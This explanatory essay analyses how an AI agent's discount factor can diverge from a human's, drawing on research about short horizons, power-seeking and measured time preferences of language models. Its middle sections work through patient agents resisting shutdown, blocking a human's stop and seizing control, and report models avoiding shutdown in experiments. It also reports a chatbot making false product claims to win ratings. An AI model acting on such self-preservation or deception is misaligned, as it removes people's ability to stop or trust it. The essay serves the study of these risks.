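*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that planning with a lower discount factor γ_l leads to the same policy as planning with the true γ and a model altered so that the next state is sometimes random, whatever the agent does. The chance of this at each step is (γ−γ_l)/γ, or about 9% for γ = 0.99 and γ_l = 0.9. Lowering the discount factor therefore has the same effect as distrusting the model's predictions, which is sensible if those predictions are poor.

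### When a shorter horizon serves the human better

Jiang and colleagues also found that a short horizon helps when data is limited, which supports a reply to the renewable-stock example. Suppose the true harvest is 0.8 per step. The human should then sell, because the harvests are worth only 79 at γ_H = 0.99. If a few good harvests lead the agent to estimate 1.2 per step, it would value them at 119 when planning at 0.99 and mistakenly keep the stock. When planning at 0.9, it would value them at 11 and sell. An error of 1 in the estimated harvest changes the value of keeping the stock by 99 at a discount factor of 0.99, but by only 9 at 0.9.

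Lefebvre and Durand divide the agent's loss into two parts. Bias is what the human would lose from the short horizon if the agent had a perfect model. Variance is the further loss from planning with an inaccurate model. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so the best horizon should get longer as the agent learns. Two other studies found this pattern. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best one rose as the model became more accurate. In *POMRL* (2022), both more data and better prior knowledge of the transition probabilities raised the best discount factor. Lefebvre and Durand add that a short horizon may be especially useful when the agent cannot observe the task's full state, as is common in real applications.

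The reply no longer applies once the agent has the right task model. If the true harvest is 5, an agent at 0.9 will sell the stock however precisely it has measured the harvest. A designer who lowered γ to make learning easier therefore has a reason to raise it again as data accumulates. (Some researchers want agents to stay short-sighted for safety, which is a separate argument.)

### The gap between discounted and total reward

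*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) measures how much a low γ can hurt performance. An agent controls an evolutionary algorithm, which searches for a solution by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the better ones. At each step, the agent decides how many new candidates to try. The test problem is to turn every bit in a string to 1. The researchers trained agents with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and judged them by undiscounted running time.

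On 300-bit strings, the best policy found with γ = 0.99 averaged a running time of 8.6 per bit, compared with 6.0 for the best found with γ = 1. A policy derived from theory took 6.3, and the best possible policy took 5.75. The gap between the two discount factors was much smaller on 50-bit strings, at 5.4 with γ = 0.99 and 4.9 with γ = 1. The researchers attribute this to episode length. The effective horizon at γ = 0.99 is 100 steps, while the policy from theory needs about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 for 100 bits.

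A higher γ did not always help. When the researchers subtracted a constant from every reward to encourage the agent to explore, the 300-bit result was better at 0.99 (5.99) than at 1 (6.28). With a different learning algorithm, raising γ did not solve the agent's problems at any setting. Learning was also less stable with a high γ, so designers may have to accept a greater risk that training fails in order to use a better objective.

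*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on how much total reward an agent can lose by learning to maximise the discounted sum. Part of the bound shrinks to zero as the agent's estimates become accurate. The rest is proportional to L × (1−γ), where L is the length of the longest possible episode, and better estimates cannot remove it. Raising γ towards 1 shrinks this part to zero, but only if L is finite. If the task contains a cycle that the agent can repeat forever, L is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for any γ below 1.

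In their example, a cycle traps the agent. In state 1, the agent can move to state 2 for a reward of −1. In state 2, it can leave the task for a reward of −1, or return to state 1 for a reward of γ. Going round the cycle from state 2 gives γ immediately and −1 at the next step, which the agent discounts to −γ. The cycle is therefore worth 0 to the agent, while leaving is worth −1, so it never leaves. Without discounting, each trip around the cycle loses 1−γ, and the losses add up without limit.

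In a fixed task like the one in Yin and colleagues' example, a high enough γ closes the gap. They conclude that raising γ can fail to do so, no matter how close it gets to 1, but their example sets one of the rewards equal to γ, so the task changes whenever γ does. If that reward stays at 0.9, an agent with a γ above about 0.966 leaves the cycle, as the designer wants. If it stays at 0.99, the agent needs a γ above about 0.997. But the smaller the loss from each trip, the higher γ has to be, and Yin and colleagues warn that values close to 1 make training slower and less stable.

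### Debts that outlast the agent's task

An agent can be short-sighted even if nobody has given it a low γ. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose process can end while its consequences continue for the human.

The agent adds its gains to a budget and subtracts its losses from it. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops. Losses beyond the budget don't count against the agent, but a human who is liable for its debts still has to pay them.

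Their example is an AI assistant that talks to a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's satisfaction so far, and the conversation ends if it runs out. Suppose the budget is 10 and one round is left.

| Type of answer | Possible rewards | Expected reward for a liable human | Expected reward for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
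| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent can lose at most its budget of 10, so it treats both −20 and −100 as −10 and chooses the very detailed answer. The human would prefer the moderate one and loses 2.5 on average. A larger penalty for the worst outcome would not change the agent's choice, because the agent would still treat it as −10.

Neither party discounts future rewards in this example. But the agent gives no weight to anything after the conversation ends, as if its γ dropped to 0 at that point, while the human still cares about what follows. This differs from a pure discount mismatch because the agent's effective horizon depends on how the task goes and how many rounds are left. With a low budget and many rounds left, the agent asks for more detail, since it would miss many future rewards if the conversation ended early. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point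 out that an agent that plans over fewer rounds than the human cares about can therefore take risks it would avoid if it planned further ahead.

They also tested five language models on a simple game. The player starts with $1 and chooses each round between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money. When told to think for as long as they needed, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 all chose gold first with three rounds to play and silver first with ten. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both cases, as did the reasoning models when told to think only briefly.

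If the player can walk away from debts, gold is the better first choice over three rounds, with an expected final wealth of $6.88 against $6.50 for silver. For an owner who has to pay the debts, the same strategy is worth $1.25, while choosing silver every time is worth $4. The researchers present the test as an illustration, not statistical evidence. The prompt did not mention an owner, so the models may have just solved the game as stated.

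### Feedback before the consequences are known

The timing of feedback during training can also shorten an agent's horizon. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If people give their ratings at the end of a conversation, they can account for later consequences only by predicting them. The same problem arises with the renewable stock when the owner reviews the agent before step 23.

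In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this immediate feedback with feedback given in hindsight. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and rated the chatbot. Under their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the shopper gave a rating only after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement.

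The researchers scored the true utility of each decision separately from the satisfaction ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. During training with immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true utility both rose.

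They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who took the shopper's role in ten scenarios.

| Average result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so those ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the early ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

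Impatience is only part of the explanation. The shoppers cared whether the product would meet their needs, but the chatbot could raise its rating by making them too optimistic. An agent with a low γ and no influence over anyone's beliefs would neglect the future but have no reason to mislead people about it. Hindsight feedback addresses both problems because the rating comes later and the chatbot's claims do not affect the simulated outcome of a purchase.

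The participants were also role-playing rather than spending their own money, and the hindsight they received covered only whether the product met a stated requirement. A product that met the requirement but broke after a year would still have earned a good rating. The agent's horizon extends only to the outcomes the simulation includes, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

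## When the agent is more patient than the human

A prize is worth 100 today and grows by 5% at each step until someone takes it. Its discounted value if taken after k steps is 100 × (1.05γ)^k, so waiting is better only if γ is above 1/1.05, or about 0.952. A human with γ_H = 0.94 wants to take it immediately, because 0.94 × 1.05 = 0.987 and each step of waiting reduces its discounted value by 1.3%. For an agent with γ_A = 0.97, each step of waiting adds 1.85%. The agent keeps waiting because it faces the same choice at every step.

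The longer the agent can wait, the more the human loses. If the prize expires after step 50, the agent takes it then, and the human gets 52% of its original value. If it expires after step 200, the human gets about 7%. With no deadline, the agent never takes the prize and the human gets nothing. In the savings problem, the loss was limited because a more patient agent still spent something at every step, but this prize is collected all at once, so the loss has no such limit.

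Waiting forever is bad for the agent too. At γ_A, taking the prize at step 1,000 is worth more than taking it at step 999, and the same is true of every later pair of consecutive steps, but never taking it is worth 0, so no best policy exists. A task with finitely many states always has a best policy, but this task has infinitely many because the prize can grow to infinitely many sizes. An agent that only compares taking the prize now with taking it one step later will wait forever and get 0, the worst possible result by its own discount factor.

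Growth usually slows eventually. The human would take any prize growing by less than 1/0.94 − 1, or 6.4% a step, while the agent waits until growth falls below 3.1%. If growth starts at 5% a step and each step's rate is 0.98 times the previous one, the human would take the prize immediately, but the agent takes it after 24 steps. Discounted at the human's rate, the prize is then worth 58% of its original value.

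A human who notices the delay can limit the damage if the agent lets them step in. Taking the prize back after ten steps leaves the human only 12% worse off, whereas the owner of the renewable stock could not undo the sale.

### Refusing to stop

For example, a project might earn 1 at every step from the next one on. Stopping it now saves 50, but it can't be restarted. Continuing is worth γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 999 at γ = 0.999, so a human with γ_H = 0.9 wants to stop and an agent with γ_A = 0.999 wants to continue. Continuing is better than stopping when γ is above 50/51, or about 0.980. If the project continues, the human loses 41, measured with the human's own discount factor.

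The agent would give up as much as 949 in reward to keep the project going. If it uses 100 of the shared reward to block the human's attempt to stop it, the human's loss rises to 141. The agent resists because it still values the rewards that would come after the stop. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, and it has no false beliefs.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a simple model of the same incentive. An agent earns r per step, and at each step humans permanently shut it down with probability p. Under human control, its expected value is r/(1−γ(1−p)). If it seizes control, it removes the shutdown risk permanently but forgoes that step's reward and loses a one-time amount C, so its expected value is γr/(1−γ) − C. The values below are for r = 1 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step.

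| γ_A | Value under human control | Value of seizing control, before the cost C | Highest C worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | none |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 908 |

If the agent loses only one step by seizing control, it gains from doing so when γ is above 1/(1+√p), which is about 0.91 when the risk p is 1%.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, that the risk of shutdown does not depend on how the agent behaves, and that the agent's reward contains no penalty for taking power from people. The last assumption may not fit a pure discount mismatch, because the agent has the human's reward function, and most people would count being overruled by a machine as bad.

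A one-time penalty in the shared reward function may not stop the agent from overriding the human. Suppose that overriding the human in the project example carries a one-time penalty of 500. Both parties agree that this is bad, but the agent still comes out 449 ahead. A patient enough agent will accept any one-time penalty, since γ/(1−γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A penalty of 2 at every step that the project runs against the human's wishes makes continuing worth less than stopping at every discount factor, because each step then earns −1. Saklakov allows for both forms when describing an aligned agent, for which the penalty for seizing control is either enormous or repeated at every later step.

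### Keeping options open

These examples use particular rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) study what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. They define a state's power as the best value an agent can achieve from that state, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the state's own reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the result to keep it finite as γ approaches 1.

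The results hold for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by reassigning the rewards of any given function among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be better than another if it is better under at least as many of these versions as it is worse.

One result holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1. It concerns two actions, A and B, that are the agent's only routes to the states involved. If the futures open to the agent after A include a copy of all those open after B, then A, which leaves more futures open, tends to be best. The copy must match the original exactly at every step, apart from the names of the states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments are this symmetrical.

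The shutdown result needs much less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent ignores rewards along the way and considers only the states where it can stay or keep returning. Shutdown is a single state with no way out. If the agent could instead settle in several other states, one of those is the best place to end up under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is better than dying immediately under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

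Turner and colleagues prove less for discount factors just below 1. They show that an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they leave to future work how this relates to which action is best for most reward functions. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of reward functions. They also conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

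In a small example, an agent can shut down or enter a lobby, and from the lobby it can go to any of 99 rooms and stay there. Each state, including shutdown, has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. With discount factor γ, shutdown is the best choice with probability 0.5 − 0.49γ. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, so shutdown and the lobby are equally likely to be the better choice. As γ approaches 1, shutdown is best only if its reward is higher than that of all 99 rooms, and the probability falls to 1%.

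A human with a discount factor of 0.5 would choose shutdown for 25.5% of these reward functions, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would choose it for 1.5%. So for at least 24% of them, the human would want the agent to shut down but the agent would choose not to.

Training makes some goals more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. In their model, the trained agent's goal is picked at random from all the goals for which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down but cannot reach any state it saw in training. They prove that it avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of these goals, where n is the number of states it can reach and keep returning to with a discounted visit count above 1.

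Raising γ raises n. A state where the agent can stay counts toward n once γ is above about 0.82 if the state takes 10 steps to reach, or about 0.97 if it takes 100. With nine such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least 90% of the goals. Krakovna and Kramar's model makes shutdown less attractive than Turner and colleagues' does, because the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which rules out goals that would penalize the agent for continuing.

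### Objections to counting reward functions

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that these theorems support predictions about real agents and objects to treating every goal that fits the training data as equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. Similarly, an agent may apply what it has learned about obeying requests to a new situation.

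Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises counting states to predict what agents will do. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the argument from more options implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe simply by adding it. If instead a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

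Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own reward function, not on reshuffled versions of it. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only the ability to achieve goals. An agent could seek it to save the whales, so more argument is needed to show that a power-seeking agent would disempower people.

The objection about reshuffled rewards is especially strong in a pure discount mismatch. Both parties know the reward function, so instead of counting, they can work out whether the agent will resist a particular stop, as it does in the project example. But a designer who has to choose γ_A before knowing the tasks is closer to the situation the theorems describe. In that situation, the lobby example gives a reason to expect more disagreement about shutdown as γ_A rises above γ_H.

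### Patience and the shutdown button

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a theorem that links this problem directly to patience, without assuming exponential discounting or random rewards.

It rests on four assumptions. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The agent cares only about how far it achieves its goals at each step and about when the button is pressed.

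Suppose an agent is patient enough, in some situation, to give up a little at an early step for a larger gain later. It might prefer a future in which it keeps running to one in which it shuts down before the later step. If so, it prefers keeping running and making that trade even more, so it would make the early sacrifice to avoid shutdown. If it instead prefers to shut down, it would give up something early to ensure shutdown rather than continue to a worse future. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

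Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. It prefers discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1, and doesn't care about running for an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It will therefore give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2. Under exponential discounting, the agent has this preference whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.99, it would give up almost 100 facts at step 1.

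The theorem also allows a patient agent to want to stop too soon. Patience makes the decision to stop matter more, but whether the agent prefers to stop or continue depends on the rewards. If we reverse the signs in the project example, continuing gives a reward of −1 at every later step and stopping gives −50 now. The human, with a discount factor of 0.9, values continuing at −9 and would rather continue, but the agent, at 0.999, values it at −999 and shuts the project down.

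Thornley proves that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, if it doesn't mind interfering with the button and interference has no other downside. Thorstad objects that a human who asks an agent to stop probably has a reason, so the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. An agent that cares about people's preferences would also see a difference between ignoring a request and never having received one.

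In a pure discount mismatch, the argument from evidence doesn't help. The agent already knows everything the human knows about the task, so it learns from the request only that γ_H is low. The argument from respect can still work if the shared reward function gives enough weight to obeying requests. But for a very patient agent, a long stream of later rewards could outweigh a one-time penalty for disobedience.

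Designers could also try to build an agent that violates one of Thornley's assumptions. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. These agents collect coins in small grid worlds, where moving onto a button gives them more time. They learn to choose at random whether to press the button, and to collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. Thorstad objects that they still choose at random even when the extra time would bring many more coins, so they can perform far worse than an ordinary agent.

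Language models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, but these provide little evidence about patience. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But they had been told to finish the problems, so they may have been following instructions rather than weighing distant rewards. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply.

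### Impatient agents can seize power too

Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising option, though they would also be less useful. But a low discount factor does not guarantee safety. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that develops the theory of Turner and colleagues, treats power as dependent on the time scale. It suggests that short-sighted agents might gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. At γ = 0, when outcomes are deterministic and rewards are random, the actions that seek the most power lead to the states with the most possible next states. At γ = 1, staying put, if the agent can, seeks as much power as any other action, because delay does not reduce the value of later rewards and the agent can still go anywhere later.

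Impatience removes an agent's reason to fight over distant rewards, but not over near ones. An agent that can give up 5 now to take over a resource and collect 10 from it at the next step will do so at any γ above 0.5. The sooner a takeover yields reward, the less patience it requires, and more capable agents may be able to make it yield reward sooner. In Saklakov's model, a higher risk of shutdown also lowers the threshold. With a 25% risk per step, the agent gains from seizing control at any γ above 2/3. If it is certain to be shut down before the next step, it gains at any γ above 1/2.

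### Who ends up with the capital

Differences in patience can also shift wealth from one party to another without any delegation or conflict. In 1928 the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that in an economy whose members differ in patience, the most patient would eventually own all the capital and everyone else would live on their wages.

A household with yearly discount factor γ keeps its wealth constant only if γ × (1 + return on capital) = 1. It adds to its wealth if the return is higher than this and runs it down if the return is lower. The return that keeps wealth constant is 3.1% for a household with a discount factor of 0.97 and 5.3% for one with 0.95. At a return of 6%, both save. As capital accumulates, the return falls, and below 5.3% the less patient household starts to spend its savings while the other keeps adding to its own. The economy settles only when the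 return reaches 3.1%, and by then the less patient household has only its wages left.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved Ramsey's conjecture for an economy in a steady state. Even if the households are alike in every other respect, the one with the highest discount factor holds all the capital. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, showed that in a model with one type of good and finitely many households that cannot borrow, the economy always approaches the same steady state, and the most patient household owns everything after a finite time.

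Even a small difference in patience is enough for the more patient person to end up with most of the wealth, although this may take a long time. Suppose two people have no wages, start with equal wealth and follow the spending rule from the savings problem. If their discount factors are 0.97 and 0.95, the ratio of their wealth grows by about 2.1% a year, whatever the return. After a century, the more patient person owns 89% of the total.

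The result requires each household's discount factor to stay fixed as the household gets richer, and each household to value wealth only for the consumption it buys. Becker also assumes that households treat the return on capital as given, which is odd for a household that owns all the capital. If that household recognized that saving more lowers the return, it might save less, and the return could then stay high enough for less patient households to keep some capital.

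Population growth can also change the outcome. Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy that new people keep entering with no wealth in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*. They find that the economy may end up as Ramsey expected, or less patient people may also hold capital in the long run. One likely reason is that a growing population needs more and more capital, so the return has to stay high enough to encourage further saving.

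The less patient household follows its own best plan at the going return and does its extra consumption early, when it values consumption most. Nobody takes its wealth or overrules its decisions, so it suffers no loss of the kind measured so far. The result still matters to people who care about the distribution of wealth itself, or about what wealth lets its owners do. It gives only indirect support to the conjecture of Turner and colleagues about patient agents and resources, because Ramsey's patient households accumulate capital by saving and trading, whereas the conjecture is about agents that gain resources at other people's expense.

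### Whose patience should count

A defender of the patient agent can accept all these calculations but object to measuring loss with γ_H, which reflects how the human weighs the future when handing over the task. With a deadline at step 50, the patient agent collects 1,147 from the growing prize. If the agent had taken the 100 at the start and the human had spent it, the human would have had nothing left at step 50. Considering only what they have from then on, the human at step 50 would be glad that the agent waited.

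The defence is stronger when the later rewards go to other people. If a different person receives the reward of 1 at each step of the project, and everyone counts equally, then after 51 steps the total exceeds the 50 saved by stopping. In that case, an impatient human who stops the project gives up other people's rewards as well as their own. This is also the usual argument for a low rate of time preference in climate policy, where many of the people affected are not yet born.

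But this cannot justify waiting forever, because without a deadline no later self ever receives the prize. It also doesn't justify every patient agent. If engineers chose γ_A to make training work, it would give future people the weight they deserve only by coincidence. An agent with a γ_A of 0.97 does not treat present and future rewards equally, since it gives a reward at step 200 only 0.2% of its full weight.

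Even a discount factor that was fair to future people would not determine who should have the final say. Someone could think that the project should continue and still object to an agent that blocks the human from stopping it, especially if nobody can be sure that the agent's task model is right. Whether the human's impatience is a mistake is a separate question.

In the project example, the human loses 41 at γ_H if the agent continues, while stopping would lose 949 at γ_A. The human and the agent already agree on everything in the task model, so they cannot use it to settle which figure should determine whether the agent continues.

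## What time preferences language models show compared with people

The agents in the examples so far each had a known discount factor, γ_A. A language model such as GPT-5 or Claude has no specified discount factor for choices about money or work, so researchers infer one from its answers to questions, most of which psychologists and economists wrote for people. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found language models less patient than people. Newer studies suggest that models are more patient, but the models' answers often depend on how the question is asked.

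### Measuring patience from choices

The usual question offers a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. Suppose a person can have $31 today or $85 in 7 days. With the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+kt), the two are equally good if

31 = 85/(1+7k), which gives k = (85/31 − 1)/7 = 0.249 per day.

Someone who waits has a k below 0.249, and someone who takes the $31 has a k above it. This choice is one of 27 in a questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby, and the other items narrow the range of k.

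| Today | Later | Delay | k at which they are equal | Answer | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | $85 | 7 days | 0.249 | Later | k is below 0.249 |
| $14 | $25 | 19 days | 0.041 | Later | k is below 0.041 |
| $55 | $75 | 61 days | 0.0060 | Today | k is above 0.0060 |

A person who gives these three answers has a k between 0.0060 and 0.041. The standard estimate is the geometric mean of the two limits, about 0.016. At that k, a reward about two months away counts half as much as an immediate one.

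Researchers can also vary one of the sums until the choice flips, which happens at the indifference point. Dividing the immediate sum by the later sum at that point gives the weight for that delay. If $1,000 now is as good as $1,300 in 6 months and $4,000 in 60 months, the weights are 0.77 and 0.25. A hyperbola with k = 0.05 per month passes through both points, but no exponential curve does. An exponential curve that matches the 6-month answer has a γ of 0.957 per month, at which the person would want about $13,800 after 60 months. Real answers are noisier, so researchers look for the curve with the smallest error over many points.

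### How patient people are

In a 1999 study by Kirby and colleagues, the average discount rate k was 0.013 per day for a control group and 0.025 for people with heroin addiction. At these rates, a reward lost half its value after a delay of 77 days for the controls and 40 days for those with heroin addiction.

Matousek, Havranek and Irsova's 2022 meta-analysis of experimental estimates suggests that the typical person is more patient than Kirby's controls. After correcting for publication bias, they put the average discount rate at 33% a year, a yearly discount factor of 0.75. Kirby's controls would give a reward one year away a weight of only 0.17, though this extrapolates beyond the delays in the questionnaire. Part of the gap may come from the size of the sums, since people tend to discount small rewards more steeply than large ones.

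A language model can be more patient than one human sample and less patient than another, because people's measured discount rates vary widely. In a 2002 review, the economists Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue listed published estimates from −6% a year to infinity. In 2022, Ruggeri and colleagues tested more than 13,000 people in 61 countries and found that choices varied with a country's economic inequality and financial circumstances. *CogBench* (2024), which adapts that study's questions for language models, notes that researchers still disagree about the exact shape of human discounting.

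### From less patient to more patient than people

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine models to choose between a smaller sum immediately and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed a basic competence test. Four of the others, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, preferred $0 now to some positive sum later. All three models that passed discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with a similar design. A hyperbolic curve fitted the discounting of the two GPT-4 models almost perfectly but fitted Gemini's poorly.

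An earlier paper, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), also estimated higher discount rates for GPT models than for people. The models were more patient when the same choices were presented in German or Mandarin.

Two years later, results from Kirby's questionnaire suggested the opposite. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to Claude, Gemini and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and compared the results with Kirby's human samples.

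| Respondent | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Human control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People with heroin addiction | 0.025 | 40 days |

Three models share the same k, probably because the questionnaire has few distinct switching values and can produce only a limited set of estimates.

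Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When no deadline was stated and the larger sum was $100,000, GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 81% of the time. Both always chose it at $300,000. Waiting the extra nine and a half years earns a return of about 18% a year for $100,000 and about 33% for $300,000. A person who discounted at the meta-analysis average of 33% would be roughly indifferent at $300,000, so both models look more patient than that person. The comparison is rough, because most human estimates come from much shorter delays, and people tend to discount less per year over long ones.

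*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurement, and its 2026 version covers 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and estimated the annual interest rate that best matched the answers. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a single rate, every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. At the one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a lower interest rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is better evidence of growing patience than a comparison across studies, because both models answered the same questions, but it covers only one pair of models.

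Fish and colleagues then told the models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply. All 15 models in this test chose correctly at least 90% of the time on average, even though the sums were close to the indifference point. A model that knows the human's discount rate can usually apply it in a choice this simple. The test does not cover long tasks in which the model must apply the rate repeatedly without a reminder.

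### What a hyperbolic curve implies

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the shape of models' discount curves. Models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The researchers found the indifference point for each delay, then compared the best exponential and hyperbolic fits. GPT-4o's answers were close to a hyperbola and far from any exponential curve. The hyperbola tended to fit better, and the exponential curve worse, for models with greater general capability.

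Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays. But the remaining weight also depends on the discount rate k. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward 60 months away keeps 25% of its weight if k = 0.05 per month, but less than 2% if k = 1 per month. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per month would give that reward 55% of its weight, more than in either hyperbolic case.

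The shape of the discount curve also matters because hyperbolic preferences can reverse over time. A model's mismatch with the human could therefore change during a task, and no single γ_A would describe it. The models answered each question separately, so the experiment did not test whether they reverse their choices as a reward approaches. The main analysis included only models whose answers formed a consistent curve, so the trend applies only to those models.

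### How easily the answers change

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found models' choices much less orderly than Fish and colleagues did. It estimated how the delay and the extra money for waiting affected the chance of choosing the later sum. A longer delay should lower that chance and more money should raise it, but most models did not follow this pattern, including several that reason before they answer. The instructions may explain some of the difference. Fish and colleagues framed the choice as a decision for a user and asked for an explanation, while *Sparks of Rationality* asked for exactly one option.

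The patience that Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured with Kirby's questionnaire largely disappeared under a second method. For each of the same 27 items, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find where the model's answer flipped. Qwen3-4B's median discount rate, k, rose from 0.0025 on the questionnaire to 0.018, above the human control group's 0.013. The control group had not taken this second test, so only the questionnaire compares models and people by the same method, and there the models look patient. But a stable preference should give similar results under both methods.

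Asking Qwen3-4B to reason in writing made its choices more extreme. It chose $31 today over $620 in seven days, which implies a k above 2.7 per day, and the reason it gave was that it might have immediate needs. When the later sum was $85, its reasoning mentioned inflation, which could hardly matter within a week. In other cases, its reasoning supported the immediate sum but its final answer was the later one. The search found a flip on 10 of the 27 items with written reasoning, compared with 26 without it. For the larger Qwen3-8B, written reasoning raised the number from 8 to 12.

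The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than the amounts of money offered. In the investment question without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Its average of 55% therefore mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option, rather than a moderate preference for waiting. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 96% and 92%, so its preference for waiting seems real.

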